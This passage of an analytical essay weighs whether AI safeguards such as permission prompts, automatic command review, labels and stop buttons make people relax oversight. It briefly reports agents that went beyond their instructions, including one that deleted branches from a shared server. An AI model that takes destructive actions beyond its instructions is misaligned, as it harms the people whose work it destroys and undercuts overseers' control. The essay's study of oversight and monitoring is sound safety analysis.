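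The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The decline within sessions looks like fatigue, but it could also come from learned trust, since people who have seen 50 harmless prompts may expect the next one to be harmless too. Testers who got through that many prompts may also have been hastier than the others to begin with. Risk compensation explains the decline less well, because nobody gave the testers a new safeguard partway through.

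Real users reject 39 percent of the whole plans an agent presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejected plans must reflect taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people will read what they approve if the question seems worth their time. A sandbox might even make people more careful. If it cuts the prompts in a session from 100 to 16, the user sees them all before becoming very fatigued.

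Many users remove protection without getting anything in return. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues describe frustrated Codex users who switch to full access or write very broad exceptions. Impatience explains this behavior better than a feeling of safety does.

Studies of smaller groups suggest that people consider risk, but not consistently. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave an agent wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see. By contrast, participants in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) used a chat assistant at least as often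 to delete records as to update them, although deletion can destroy data. Their choices varied more by person than by task. They may still have handled the risk of deletion by giving more careful instructions.

To separate the explanations, a company could give a random half of its users the sandbox mode that keeps the usual prompts, and tell them the sandbox is on. If those users then approved more freely or gave the agent bigger jobs than the rest, fatigue couldn't be the reason.

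### Whether automatic review makes users worse off

Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Out of 1,000 such commands, auto mode would let through about 110 and the testers about 864. Business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 percent more code changes. If that extra work brought 25 percent more dangerous commands, auto mode would let through about 138. The increase would offset less than 4 percent of the reduction from 864 to 110.

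But the reviewer doesn't check the quality of the code. If each change is as likely as before to contain a bug, 25 percent more changes means 25 percent more bugs. The worst accidents then become rarer while ordinary ones become more common. That isn't obviously bad, since customers also get 25 percent more finished work. The firms that adopted auto mode may have been growing faster anyway, in which case auto mode caused less of the increase in both bugs and finished work.

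Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, and flagged sessions are unusual, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

The benefit also depends on what the user did before. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The company considers that a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reads every prompt. Its own staff have had accidents with agents, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project)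 from a shared server.

### Experiments with labels, warnings and override buttons

If people overrate safeguards, an AI system with a safety certificate should attract more trust. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. Each person got one of four advisers: a human, an AI with no quality label, an AI with a certificate, or an AI with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

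| Adviser | Average amount entrusted | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no label | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences among the AI advisers were not statistically significant, and neither the certificate nor the proof raised people's stated trust. But each group had only about 130 people, so by a rough calculation the proof could still have added as much as €12,000. The certificate also came with a warning that it didn't guarantee correct functioning, and companies may not state this so plainly. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which similar labels increased trust and another in which they didn't.

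Letting people override an algorithm had a clearer effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 73.9 percent of participants chose to rely on an algorithm when they could adjust its predictions, compared with 51.1 percent when they couldn't. Showing people how the algorithm worked made no significant difference. The extra reliance could be risk compensation, because a mistake matters less to people if they can correct it, or people may like having a say. It isn't necessarily bad, since the algorithm may predict better than they do.

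An override or stop button on an agent helps only if the user notices the problem in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a review of agent failures, notes that users who regained control generally did so from outside the program, for instance through an administrator. It adds that people can undo an action only if the designers kept what is needed to reverse it. A stop button could therefore give people a false sense of security, like that of a developer who overrates its filter, and encourage them to hand over more work than the button lets them take back.

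Warnings seem to change what people think more than what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. Labels that disclosed the flattery slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), live warnings made people more critical of individual answers without significantly changing their overall trust in chatbots. The paper raises the possibility that an answer without a warning then looks safer than it otherwise would. If so, a good filter for one danger might mislead people about others.

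A chatbot that sometimes declines to answer sends a similar signal. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people either an AI that advised them on every financial decision or one that openly withheld advice on some. Both gave equally good advice. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of it from the selective AI, while others tended to accept less. These self-described experts apparently accepted more because they tired less with fewer recommendations to weigh, which again isn't risk compensation. Since the advice was sound, accepting more of it was probably an improvement, but accepting more bad advice would do harm.

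### Drivers who supervise their cars

The closest evidence from daily life comes from partly automated cars, which steer and keep their distance from the car ahead while the driver watches for mistakes. Unlike the seat belts and brakes covered in older car safety research, these systems do part of the driving. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, reported on a trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 20 volunteers each drove a car for a month. Ten had a Volvo with partial automation, and ten had a Range Rover whose only automation was keeping its distance. Drivers using the Volvo's system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the start.

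The Volvo was no safer at the end of the month than at the beginning, so the change looks like learned trust or habit. The trial had only ten drivers, and it measured attention, not crashes. In 2024 the institute reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla that warned them when they seemed inattentive. The drivers learned to respond to the first warning before it escalated, but kept doing other things between warnings. Experienced users of coding agents might likewise learn to step in quickly without watching any more closely.

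The institute also looked at crash and insurance records in 2024 and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Drivers' inattention may be offsetting a real benefit, or the systems may add little safety to begin with.

### Human oversight as an excuse for bad algorithms

Governments often require an official to check an algorithm's recommendation, for example about who should receive a benefit. Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, so the requirement makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official when something goes wrong. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would instead make it justify using one at all, show evidence that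 the proposed oversight works, and get public approval.

Anthropic's test with hired testers supports the first part of the argument, at least for rapid, repetitive approvals. The second part is harder to establish because it depends on what the agency would have done without the requirement. If the agency would have dropped the algorithm, the official's presence does harm by making the algorithm acceptable. If the agency would have used it anyway, even a reviewer who catches one serious error in seven prevents some harm.

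One can also reply that oversight fails mainly when people have to answer the wrong question. Programmers who approve almost every command still reject many plans, so an official might do better with a few difficult cases than with hundreds of routine ones. Green's demand for evidence would allow this if the agency showed that its officials catch errors.

### Stronger controls and wider deployment by firms

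Employers also decide how much access their agents get. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. It says safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but a failure could now do more damage. It adds that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight". This comes close to describing risk compensation explicitly, though the company also gives another reason, that holding back means giving up more as agents become more capable. If the chance of an outage fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 400, but an outage lasted 80 hours instead of 10, the expected downtime would double from 0.1 to 0.2 hours.

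Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models this decision for a firm that worries about security breaches. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d) so as to maximize its profit:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability and μ is how well the firm's organization can use it. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, and λαθ is the damage a breach does. Better internal controls, such as limits on which data each system can reach, lower λ. Damage rises with capability because Choi assumes firms give more capable AI wider access before their controls catch up.

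With μ set at 5 and invented values for the rest, the firm's best choices are:

| Capability (θ) | Damage factor (λ) | Deployment (α) | Security spending (d) | Chance of breach | Expected breach loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 12 |

The first two rows illustrate Choi's main result, that better AI can lead a firm to deploy less when its controls are weak. In the third row, the firm cuts the damage factor by three quarters. If it changed nothing else, its expected breach loss would fall from 8 to 2. Instead it triples its deployment and the loss rises to 12, an offset of about 167 percent. The loss returns to 8 only if the controls cut the damage factor to a sixteenth of its original value.

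The firm is still much better off, because its profit rises from 2 to 18, but customers whose data leak in a breach may not be. If they lose as much as the firm does, their expected loss also rises from 8 to 12, and they get none of the profit. Choi shows that when outsiders also lose from a breach, better AI lowers the level of deployment that is best for society under more conditions.

These results come from a formula rather than from observed firms, and they depend on the link between capability and access. A firm can weaken that link by giving each agent only the access its task requires. The formula also covers only breaches. If agents make ordinary mistakes at a steady rate, a firm that triples its deployment will have three times as many mistakes, regardless of how its controls affect breaches.
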